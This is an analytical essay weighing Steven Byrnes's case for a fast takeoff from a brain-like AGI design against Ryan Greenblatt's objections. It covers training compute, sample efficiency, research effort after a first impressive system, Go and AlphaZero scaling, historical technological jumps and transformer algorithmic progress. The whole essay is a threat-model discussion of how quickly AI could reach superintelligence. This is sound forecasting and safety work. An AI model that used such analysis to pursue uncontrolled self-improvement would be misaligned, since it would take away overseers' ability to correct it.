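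Byrnes replies that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, most messages would stay inside one chip. He calculates that the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the total, though he says he is no expert and distrusts some of the inputs. He also argues more generally that chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up its work and still run it at a hundred times human speed. This is persuasive as far as the hardware goes.

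Gathering experience could take longer than the computing. If an AGI could learn only by controlling a robot in the real world, faster chips would not shorten its training, because objects would not fall and people would not talk any faster. Byrnes expects nearly all the training to come from videos, books and virtual environments, with a little practice on real objects at the end. He notes that people who grew up in the real world adapt to virtual reality very quickly, and he expects an AGI trained in virtual environments to adapt quickly to the real world too.

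Several copies could also gather different experiences at once and merge what they learned. Developers do something like this with today's networks when they process thousands of examples together and average the resulting changes. Splitting up the learning would help less with knowledge that has to be learned in order, since one copy can't learn algebra while another is still learning to count. Copies that learn separately for a long time may also come to represent the same things differently, which would make merging harder.

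Byrnes assumes that training would be at least 100 times faster than human development, because an AGI could process information faster, gain experience in parallel and avoid the time people waste. A 100-fold speed-up would shorten thirty years to 110 days, while finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of nearly 800-fold. Training could also need less than thirty years' worth of development, as he observes that the brightest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. Still, a few months fits his assumptions better than a couple of weeks.

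### The dispute over sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. It affects the total computing needed for training, which is roughly the computing used per example multiplied by the number of examples. Anyone who uses the lifetime anchor assumes that an AGI could learn from about as much experience as a person gets.

Language models learn far less efficiently from data than people do. A 12-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a hundred thousand times as much. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, questions whether models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and suggests that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

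If the brain is more sample-efficient than deep learning because it has a better algorithm, finding that algorithm might greatly reduce the computing needed for training. The June 2026 essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* offers other explanations, most of which would mean that training takes more computing.

On this account, much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning how objects and people move. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by altering a simple video game so that its ladders, monsters and keys were unrecognisable. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game but more than twenty to finish the altered one, and many resorted to memorising moves. A learning program with no prior knowledge of such objects did about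 as well on both versions.

Children also take in far more than words. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, allowing for overlap between the two eyes. A child is awake for 200 million seconds before the age of twelve, so the brain receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits from the eyes in that time. The text used to train a leading model contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits once redundancy is removed, so the child has received about 15 times as much data.

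Another explanation is practice in the imagination. Some AI systems learn a model of their environment and train inside it. EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, and Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings. These systems need little real experience but do much more computing for each piece of it.

Then there is size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in one of the largest language models. Larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance. Researchers summarise the pattern for language models as

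loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. Evolution could enlarge the brain but could not give it millions of years of childhood, so it ended up with a huge N and a small D. Computing power goes furthest when the two grow together, which makes the brain's arrangement an expensive way to learn. The formula also shows the limits of this explanation. Increasing N shrinks only the middle term, so under this law no network is large enough to make up fully for having too little data.

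The essay concludes that training an AGI will probably take at least a thousand times more computing than the best gaming card can supply, and that most ways of closing the gap would use more computing than today's leading systems do. It gives no total, but a gaming card performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the lifetime anchor and below GPT-4's training compute.

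Byrnes replied in a comment on the essay that sample efficiency is not his main reason for expecting training to need little computing. He relies more on his estimate of how much computing the brain does. He also challenged the idea that children learn quickly because their senses supply so much data. He recalled that vision provides more than 99% of that data, yet said that people born blind and deafblind people are as intelligent as sighted people, except on tasks that depend directly on a missing sense. If his rough percentages are right, touch and the other remaining senses would supply about 10¹³ bits in twelve years, less than a tenth of the information in a leading model's training text.

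The intelligence of deafblind people is good evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on large amounts of visual and auditory input. It isn't evidence against the explanations based on inherited knowledge and brain size, since deafblind people have the same kind of brain as everyone else.

Byrnes gives less weight to imagined practice. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number would still matter even if nearly all the games had been simulated internally. People replaying a memory are mostly not attending to the world, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. When asked whether the brain might unconsciously run much faster simulations, he said he found that implausible.

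The lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP already includes any extra computing the brain uses to learn from few examples. It covers everything the brain does in thirty years, awake or asleep, including any imagined practice and the computing needed to use so many synapses. The brain may therefore use more computing per example than language models do, but still use less in total than GPT-4's training did.

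The best reason to expect a total above the anchor is that the anchor leaves out what evolution had already done before birth. If children learn quickly because they inherit useful assumptions about objects, places and people, engineers will have to work those assumptions out, use computing to search for them, or have the system learn them from extra data. According to the essay, the same is true of inborn rewards such as curiosity, which may be simple, and of more specialised drives, which may not be.

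Some methods save both data and computing. In one experiment that the essay describes, researchers briefly trained a language model on patterns from simple artificial rules before showing it any text. It then learned up to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a model that had started with ten times as much ordinary text. The writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, varied and carefully filtered data, and expects this to save both too. These ideas leave open the possibility that training would need little computing, but a 1.6-fold gain is far smaller than a thousandfold one.

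Byrnes and the essay disagree most directly about driving. Byrnes says that no existing general method could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours, because if one could, somebody would have used it to build self-driving cars instead of doing it the hard way. The essay replies that the computers in cars are too small. A recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough only for a network thousands of times smaller than the brain. The essay gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If someone tried this and it worked, that would be evidence that the obstacle is small hardware rather than a missing algorithm.

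### Engineering and repeated runs

Turning a prototype into software that uses many chips well would also take time. In 2021, Byrnes guessed three to six years, adapting the figure from the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2. AI systems could do little programming then, so the software part should go faster now. New chip designs would still take years to reach the market, but a method that runs well on graphics chips would not need them.

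His low figures for computing assume that most of the efficiency work is complete. A small team would have to do that work early. If the first rough version needed a thousand times more than 2 × 10²² FLOP, a full training run would take as much computing as GPT-4's, and the team could only test pieces of the method until it needed less. A rich company could pay for the inefficient run and have an impressive result years sooner, before doing the efficiency work.

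Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full-length training runs, along with many small experiments. He cites GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full scale only once, after choosing its settings by extrapolating from smaller models. Developers can also run several variants at once and may be able to repair a half-trained system instead of starting again.

GPT-3 is a hopeful precedent, because language models improve smoothly and developers can use small ones to predict how large ones will behave. But Byrnes expects a brain-like system to show little ability for most of its training. If so, developers will learn less about the finished system from small or short experiments, and some faults may appear only near the end of a full run. Developers who also have to find the right training signals, as Marblestone expects, might need quite a few attempts.

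Ten full runs in a row would take less than eight months if each took 23 days, and more than three years if each took 116 days. Two 116-day runs would fit into eight months. With runs of 3.2 years, Byrnes's two-year limit would hold only if the first impressive result came late in a run that went on to produce superintelligence.

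## How much research separates a first impressive system from superintelligence?

Training runs of a few weeks allow a fast takeoff only if researchers don't need a long series of discoveries between runs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting a brain-like system from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research, over at most two years. By his reading, the *AI 2027* scenario requires millions of person-years for the same progress.

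### Thirty person-years or millions

Fifteen people do thirty person-years of research in two years. A million person-years is more than thirty thousand times as much, but it can still fit into a single year if AIs do the work. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for his employer, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that an AI company with fully automated research could run the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each thinking fifty times faster than a person. Together they would do as much work in a year as a million people. Byrnes and *AI 2027* can therefore predict takeoffs of similar length while disagreeing enormously about how much work a takeoff involves.

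For the same reason, Byrnes could greatly underestimate the remaining research and still be right about the two-year limit. If 3,000 person-years remained instead of 30, a company with 1,500 researchers on the problem might finish in two years, as long as they could divide the work. A team of fifteen would need two centuries. An error that large would therefore weaken the idea that a small group could reach superintelligence far more than it would weaken the two-year limit. But some research is hard to divide, because people must see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

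The estimate excludes the work needed to reach the relevance threshold, which Byrnes expects to be hard. He counts a system as past the threshold if, for example, it helps with AI research or bioweapons research, opens up huge commercial opportunities, or is just "visibly intelligent". He expects that, until shortly before superintelligence, the new method will have about the same standing as probabilistic programming has now. Probabilistic programming is a technique for writing programs that reason about uncertainty. It beats a few benchmarks and has some niche uses and enthusiasts, but most people ignore it. Researchers could work for thousands of person-years on a brain-like design in similar obscurity without contradicting his estimate.

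### Obstacles below and above the threshold

Byrnes expects so little work mainly because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core. He also thinks language models may stall near the level of the people they copy. A brain-like system would lack the shortcut of copying, so to pass the threshold it would have to use language and do intellectual work that language models can't. Byrnes says every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine would also prevent this, so a system that passed the threshold would already have overcome them all.

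This argument depends on his list of obstacles, and commenters on the essay have suggested others that could remain unsolved in a useful system. One expects memory and continual learning to work badly at first and improve gradually. An AI that forgot most of what it had learned last month might still solve valuable problems that take a week, but it couldn't run a company. Another commenter points out that a brain-like AI would also learn from people, even if it didn't copy them, and that this help runs out near the limits of human knowledge. Students learn quickly from textbooks and teachers, then slow down when they reach the research frontier, and an AI might do the same. Byrnes could answer that a million fast copies would soon push the frontier forward, but that answer relies on numbers and speed to get past a slow stretch near human level.

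Greenblatt's main reply is that developers could mix imitation into the new design, for instance by using 10²⁶ FLOP to train an early version on the best human data. More research would then remain to be done after people noticed the design.

Byrnes responds with a thought experiment. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. If engineers installed a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, Byrnes thinks it would hinder her understanding. Predicting what Bob would say would help her, but Byrnes classes that as predictive learning, which he accepts brains do. He expects any design that mixes in true imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse. Such a system would never reach his threshold, so its existence wouldn't count against his estimate.

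Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat what they have seen, since training on random code makes them better in many other settings. He thinks it doesn't matter what the training is called as long as human data helps a system through the human range. He is right about the name, because if predicting people gives a brain-like system a head start, developers will have a useful system earlier.

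Go provides some evidence on this. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how earlier versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from thousands of human games and then by reinforcement learning. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen world titles, which no earlier program could have done. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat that version 100 games to 0 after three days of training. Imitation gave the developers an impressive system sooner, as Greenblatt would expect, and they got a stronger one by dropping it, as Byrnes would expect. But the version that combined imitation with reinforcement learning also did much better than earlier programs, which is evidence against Byrnes's view that such mixtures would be no better than what already exists.

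### Room above human level

Byrnes thinks there would be several easy ways to improve a human-level system, none of which people can use on their own brains. Engineers could give it more neurons, run it faster, and make it more interested in ideas than in status and gossip. They could also copy it and merge what the copies learn.

Greenblatt agrees that there is plenty of room above human level, and he has tried to estimate how much size alone would add. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of about 12%, and people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size equals about twenty successive increases of 12%, so it would add about 6 standard deviations if the pattern held. He considers lower figures too, partly because AI developers usually split extra computing between a larger network and more data.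 Ten times the training compute therefore makes the network only about three times larger, which would add about 3 standard deviations. The genes that make brains larger may also make them healthier in other ways, so size itself may explain only part of the difference in IQ. All these figures are long extrapolations, since nobody has measured a human brain anywhere near ten times the usual size, but they suggest that a brain-like design would benefit a good deal from more hardware.

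Byrnes himself raises an objection, which he associates with Christiano. Developers could use size, speed and copying to make up for an immature design before it reaches human level. A company that needed 100,000 chips to bring a poor design up to human level couldn't easily make the system ten times larger the following month. It would have used up much of the easy improvement in reaching human level.

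He argues that takeoff would be slow only if a specific bottleneck let the new design do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. That bottleneck would have to be hard to fix, and he can't think of one that would be hard enough. He allows that there might be ten thousand small obstacles instead of one large one, but thinks that's unlikely because intelligence has a simple core.

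It is fair to ask for a named bottleneck, but the lack of an answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers often discover what will hold them up only when they get there. A single bottleneck that took 300 person-years to remove would make his estimate of the research ten times too low, although 150 people might still remove it in two years.

### A thousandfold inefficiency

Greenblatt suggests that training compute could be a bottleneck, because the first systems to match top human experts might take a thousand times as much computation to train as a human brain performs in a lifetime. These systems would already be better than people at many particular tasks. Takeoff would then last roughly as long as it took developers to find methods as efficient as the brain's, or to build enough chips that they didn't need such methods.

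His other estimates give an idea of how long that is. In the Redwood essay, he estimates that ordinary AI progress, from better methods and more chips combined, is equivalent to multiplying computing power by about fifteen each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes two and a half years. In the first year after AI fully takes over AI research, he expects better methods to be equivalent to a millionfold increase in computing power, or a thousandfold in six months at an even pace. His bottleneck therefore leads to a takeoff of between six months and a few years.

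Low efficiency would also put the first systems out of reach of a small team. One 2025 estimate in the comments on Byrnes's essay puts the cost of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's computing, at $200,000, which thousands of groups could pay. A system that needed a thousand times as much computing would cost $200 million to train, and probably only large companies and governments would pay that.

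Byrnes expects researchers to remove most of this inefficiency while the method is still obscure. But they may not have time if a rich company tries an inefficient version at full scale.

Greenblatt also pointed to language models, whose simple core took years to develop. Byrnes asked what the efficiency improvements were. Greenblatt said that companies keep much of this secret and that a proper review would be useful. He recommended a paper by DeepSeek.

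*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) contrasts two schools of thought. One holds that once people try to do something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other expects thousands of person-years of small discoveries, which together make the method many times more efficient. Byrnes belongs to the first school and loosely associates it with Christiano. In 2018 Christiano said that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given all the technology of 2017 except its AI, could plausibly get near the best results of 2017 in three years. That is sixty person-years, which is surprisingly close to Byrnes's own figure, given that Christiano expects gradual progress.

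Byrnes concludes that language models support the first school, because he attributes much of their apparent gain in efficiency to better data and other causes outside the core learning algorithm. But he calls the analogy weak evidence either way. He has never trained a language model, and he hadn't checked a similar study of image recognition. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods missing from the main study Byrnes relied on.

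He also gives two reasons why a brain-like design would need less work than language models did. It wouldn't get its abilities from its training data, so developers could skip the long effort to collect better data. And it would need so little computing that they could test ideas much faster.

Each reason depends on something else in the argument. Developers who skip the data would still have to build virtual environments and find training signals that work, which might take just as long. Experiments are fast only if training takes little computing power, so the low estimate of research time depends partly on the low estimate of computing needs. Someone who thinks the first version will need a large cluster should also expect more years of research, because each experiment will be slower and fewer people could run one.

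Byrnes's remaining reason is that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Nobody knows how to use most of these details in AI. He thinks that once researchers understood in outline how the brain figures things out, they could quickly look up whatever trick they were missing. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AIs can do AI research.

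Reading all 100,000 papers at an hour each would take about fifty person-years of full-time work, which is more than Byrnes's entire estimate. Researchers wouldn't need to read them all, and language models can search them. But the papers describe what cells and circuits do, and researchers would have to run experiments to find out which of these details matter for learning. The literature would be most useful to a team with many capable AI assistants, but that team would be relying partly on the increase in research effort that Byrnes says his takeoff doesn't need.

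### Three ways to time the game of Go

Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little. Greenblatt replies that AI took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Both are right, because Greenblatt is measuring the progress of the whole field, while Byrnes is considering only programs like AlphaZero.

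| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Go programs better than beginners (by 1987) | Better than the best player (2017) | At least 30 years |
| AlphaGo first beats a professional (October 2015) | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player (May 2017) | 19 months |
| AlphaGo Zero level with about the 1,000th best player | Slightly better than the best player | 25 hours |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives the dates for the first period. Other games also took decades. Chess programs took about forty years to get from their first full games in the 1950s to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997. Draughts programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). Programs for the video game StarCraft took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level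 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Progress was quickest in recognising objects in photographs, where programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

These histories are good evidence that the human range is not always narrow. They are weaker evidence about what follows a new design, because each of the long ones covers several designs and decades in which computers got faster. The early dates are also rough. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure how long programs took to cross the human range, notes that for some tasks people have only tested programs against experts.

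Nineteen months best matches Byrnes's own way of counting. In October 2015 AlphaGo did something no existing program could do, and it was clearly superhuman within two years. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero has seventeen authors. If all of them had worked on it full-time from October 2015 to October 2017, they would have put in 34 person-years. This estimate is crude because some authors had other work and the count omits the engineers who built the chips and software, but it is close to the top of Byrnes's range.

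The case also fits Greenblatt's description of how a takeoff would begin, with an impressive but imperfect version that needs a lot of hardware, followed by an efficient one. The first version of AlphaGo used imitation and ran on 176 graphics chips, as Silver and Hassabis report, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four specialised ones. Go therefore supports a takeoff of about two years, but not the idea that it would start on a handful of chips.

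The 25 hours need more explanation. Players' strength in Go is measured in Elo points, and a player who is *d* points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

of the available points. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of the AlphaGo Zero paper, gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning when the gap is 200 points. One version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2400 to 4000 between hours 15 and 40 of its training. With a gap of 1,600 points, the program at hour 15 could expect to win about one game in ten thousand against the program at hour 40.

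Greenblatt converts this into human terms by placing 2400 at about the level of the thousandth best player in the world and 4000 slightly above the best. If 100,000 people play, the thousandth best is in the top 1%, about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best is about 4.3 above it. The program therefore gained about 2 standard deviations while its total training time grew a little less than threefold. Two threefold increases are roughly a tenfold increase, so ten times the computing would add about 4 standard deviations.

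He uses a range of 2–4 because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. DeepMind's larger final version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. The LessWrong forum essay *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that the human range of IQ, from 3 standard deviations below average to 3 above, corresponds to nearly a hundredfold difference in training compute, or about 3 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

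Greenblatt then asks how much more computing would take a program from a skilled human, at 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level, at 7.5. The difference is 5.5. If each tenfold increase in computing adds *r* standard deviations, the required increase is 10^(5.5/*r*):

| Gain per tenfold increase (standard deviations) | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times |
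| 2 | 560 times |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt's own answer is 30 to 300 times, which corresponds to gains of roughly 2.2 to 3.7. The last row uses the gain he actually expects for AI in general when it matches top humans, which he bases mostly on language models. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing. OpenAI's early reasoning models improved at a similar rate in programming and mathematics contests.

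This extra computing involves no research. Nobody improved AlphaGo Zero's design between hours 15 and 40, so an increase of 30 to 300 times is compatible with Byrnes's lower limit of zero person-years. How expensive the increase would be depends on how efficient the system was to begin with. Byrnes estimates 2 × 10²² FLOP for a human-level system, and 300 times that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what was used to train GPT-4. Greenblatt's inefficient system would already have cost $200 million to match top experts. Going 3 standard deviations beyond the best person would multiply that by 6 to 32 at the rates from Go, bringing it to between $1 billion and $7 billion. At Greenblatt's general rate, it would multiply the cost by more than 300.

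Even the famous training times relied on a lot of hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, reports that the program overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. During those hours, 5,000 specialised chips were generating games for it to learn from. Ten chips would have needed nearly three months to generate as many. The paper also offers some support for Byrnes, because DeepMind needed only a few changes to turn a Go program into one that also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, with the same settings for all three.

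Go is an unusually easy subject for this kind of learning. Its rules are exact, so a program can play millions of games at no risk and always get a clear result. It can also search ahead before each move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, puts the value of search at about 2,000 Elo points. Without search, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero would drop from 5,185 to about 3,200, below the best people on Greenblatt's scale. He thinks the gain per tenfold increase might be closer to 1 standard deviation without search. An AGI trying to found a company or develop a drug would have no exact simulator to search in, and some of its mistakes would waste money and time.

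### Where the count starts

Greenblatt gives about 3% to the most extreme sudden takeoff, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% is not Greenblatt's probability that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt gives about 10% to a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. He expects takeoff to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, and notes that the length depends on what one counts. That range overlaps with Byrnes's.

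Some of Greenblatt's doubt comes from the money that investors have put into AI. A gradual takeoff would involve heavy investment before superintelligence, while a sudden takeoff by a small team could happen with or without it. Greenblatt thinks this should shift the odds by about two to one against the sudden view. Someone who was 50% confident in that view would drop to 33%, and someone who was 90% confident would drop to 82%. The investment is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky, who expected AI to have little economic effect before superintelligence. It hardly counts against Byrnes's version, because he expects language models to be cheap and widespread by the time the new design arrives.

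The two men came closest to agreement over another comparison with Go. Byrnes likened language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, and the new design to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the comparison held, language models would be doing a substantial share of human work before the new design appeared, and the new design would then need a year or two and vast amounts of computing to beat the best people. That is far from a system that a small group trains in a basement. Byrnes had called the comparison imperfect, and he didn't return to it. In his last reply in the thread, from February 2026, he discussed only progress in language models and stood by the essay. He made the same point in a note he added to the essay in July 2026.

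Part of the disagreement is only about when takeoff begins. Suppose a hybrid of a language model and a brain-like design earns money for three years without doing anything that ordinary language models can't. Over the next year, it improves until it is superintelligent. Greenblatt could call this a four-year takeoff and Byrnes could call it a one-year takeoff, even if they agreed on all the facts. Safety researchers would still care about the first three years, because during that time they could test an early version of the dangerous design.

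The other disagreements are factual, and evidence on some of them could arrive before a takeoff. If small groups match language models on hard tasks with a thousandth of the computing, Byrnes's expectation that the efficiency work comes early will look much more plausible. If the new design first becomes known as an inefficient program running on a giant cluster, Greenblatt's bottleneck will deserve the most attention. Researchers can also test the dispute about imitation on a small scale by training early brain-like systems with and without human examples and comparing how soon they become useful. It is harder to test how much research will remain after the threshold, because nobody can count the missing discoveries in advance.

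## What past inventions and past AI progress suggest

Since nobody can count the discoveries that a future design will need, one alternative is to check how suddenly earlier inventions arrived and how much work followed them. Paul Christiano drew on that history to argue for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at AI research will speed up the field before anyone builds an excellent one.

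Christiano also responds to the comparison with chimpanzees. He argues that natural selection wasn't favoring chimpanzees that were better at technology or at passing on knowledge, so large and easy gains in those abilities could go unrealized for millions of years. Once selection began to favor these abilities in human ancestors, progress was quick. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they are less likely to miss such gains. This weakens the analogy with evolution, but only if developers know where to look for the gains.

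Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That definition fits Byrnes's scenario poorly. Language models could double world output in four years, and a brain-like design could then go from its first impressive result to superintelligence in a month. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though safety researchers would have had only a month with the dangerous design.

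Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the essay in 2021. Christiano argued that when many well-funded people search for improvements, they find the valuable ones early, so a huge gain from one idea would mean that all of them had missed an enormous profit. This argument is strongest where many people are searching. Brain-like AI has attracted far less money than language models, so an overlooked idea is more likely there, though it becomes less likely as investors put more money into alternatives to language models.

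Yudkowsky objected that people can always name a forerunner afterwards. A forerunner gives useful warning only if people can recognise it as one beforehand. The first transatlantic telegraph cable is an example. Before 1858 a message took more than a week to cross by ship, and the new cable could carry one in less than a day, until it failed after about three weeks. In hindsight the cable was an obvious next step, because telegraphs had worked on land for years and a cable already ran under the English Channel. But a half-finished cable carries no messages, so anyone tracking the speed of transatlantic news would have seen a sudden jump.

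The two men also made a small public bet on surprises in AI. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky, favouring him by about two to one, and it concerns how well people forecast language models rather than what a new design would do.

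### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) is the best attempt to count sudden jumps in technology. The researchers collected records for nearly forty technological trends, such as the longest bridge and the most powerful explosive. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once. If bridge spans had been growing by five metres a year, for example, a bridge 500 metres longer than expected would count as a hundred years of progress.

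They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress in one step, spread over nine of the trends. Two were Atlantic telegraph cables, and another was the George Washington Bridge of 1931, whose 1,067-metre main span was nearly double the previous record. Most of the trends were on the list because somebody suspected they contained a jump, so the share of all technology trends with a jump this large is probably well below nine in forty. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI should therefore start out doubting any claim of such a jump.

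The most dramatic case is the first nuclear weapons, which in 1945 released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier bombs. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the early bombs were so expensive. They also took more than six years to build after physicists discovered fission, and the American project employed over 100,000 people at its peak. One physical principle can therefore produce a huge leap, but the bomb is a poor precedent for ten people with a few chips making one.

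The history of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, is a closer match for what Byrnes expects. From 1973, the best material known worked only below about 23 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 two physicists found a ceramic that worked at about 35 degrees. Other laboratories immediately tried variations, and within about a year one had reached 93. A modest success with a new class of material had attracted attention and led to a large improvement within Byrnes's two-year limit. Christiano could point out that the slightly worse version did come first. Progress also slowed soon afterwards, and the record was only around 133 degrees in 1993, so the field's limit was not far above the temperature reached in the jump.

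Byrnes doesn't need sudden jumps to be common, because he bases his case on a simple core specific to intelligence. His examples of long-overlooked ideas, causal inference and the Riemann hypothesis (which resisted proof until November 2026), also answer Christiano's point about crowded searches. They are weaker evidence about what happens after a discovery, since neither required building a working machine.

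### What followed the transformer

Language models offer a more direct test of how much research remains after researchers find a working design. The transformer architecture appeared in 2017. If nearly all later progress came from giving it more computing power, that would support Byrnes's expectation that little research remains. If progress required a long series of better methods, that would support Greenblatt's view instead.

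Researchers measure better methods by how much computing they save. A new method that matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the FLOP is a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of past language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with the computing needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. On the face of it, this gain reflects a very long series of improvements.

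*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which inventions produced this gain. The team took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computing the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains, including the gain from the move to the transformer itself, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but when the team made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Methods they didn't test, such as better ways of breaking text into tokens, might add somewhat less than another tenfold. At small scale, the team could therefore explain less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the supposed 22,000-fold.

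They propose that most of the rest comes from inventions that help more as training runs grow. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading networks before the transformer, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, as transformers grew, those with modern components improved at nearly the same rate as those with 2017 components.

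The other change that matters more at scale is in how developers divide computing between a larger network and more data. From 2020, many followed a rule that called for too little data. Researchers corrected it in 2022. The mistake reduced efficiency slightly in small training runs and more in large ones.

Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. The transformer contributes 352-fold, the corrected rule 3.7-fold, and everything else together about 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally, the transformer and the corrected rule make up 88% of the total.

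These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The comparison also leaves out better training data, because the team considered its effect too uncertain. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that the 22,000-fold gain came from thousands of small inventions.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes explains how the larger figure could arise. Suppose developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the runs got bigger, a researcher who used the LSTM as a baseline would report tenfold progress in methods since 2018, even though nobody had invented anything in that time.

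This history supports part of Byrnes's argument, because one idea mattered far more than the many adjustments that followed it, and people who wanted its benefits mostly had to buy chips. It gives less support to his picture of a small team. In experiments at modest scale, the transformer looked several times better than its predecessor, not hundreds of times. A group with ten chips might likewise badly underestimate a new design, and a company with a data centre would be the first to see what it could do.

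The delay before the transformer's full benefits appeared may also be a poor guide to the future. The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase took more than three years. Developers of a new design could use existing data centres. If the design's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did, they might make in months the progress that took several years with language models.

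### How much improvement came later?

Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting gains from the transformer and the corrected rule for dividing up computing. He attributes a factor of two or three to "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied together account for a factor of less than 1.5, he estimates, and methods they left out account for about two. An earlier draft put the total at three to five. He raised it within weeks after commenters objected, and it may still be too low.

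He tested his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight H100s, which cost $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
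|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
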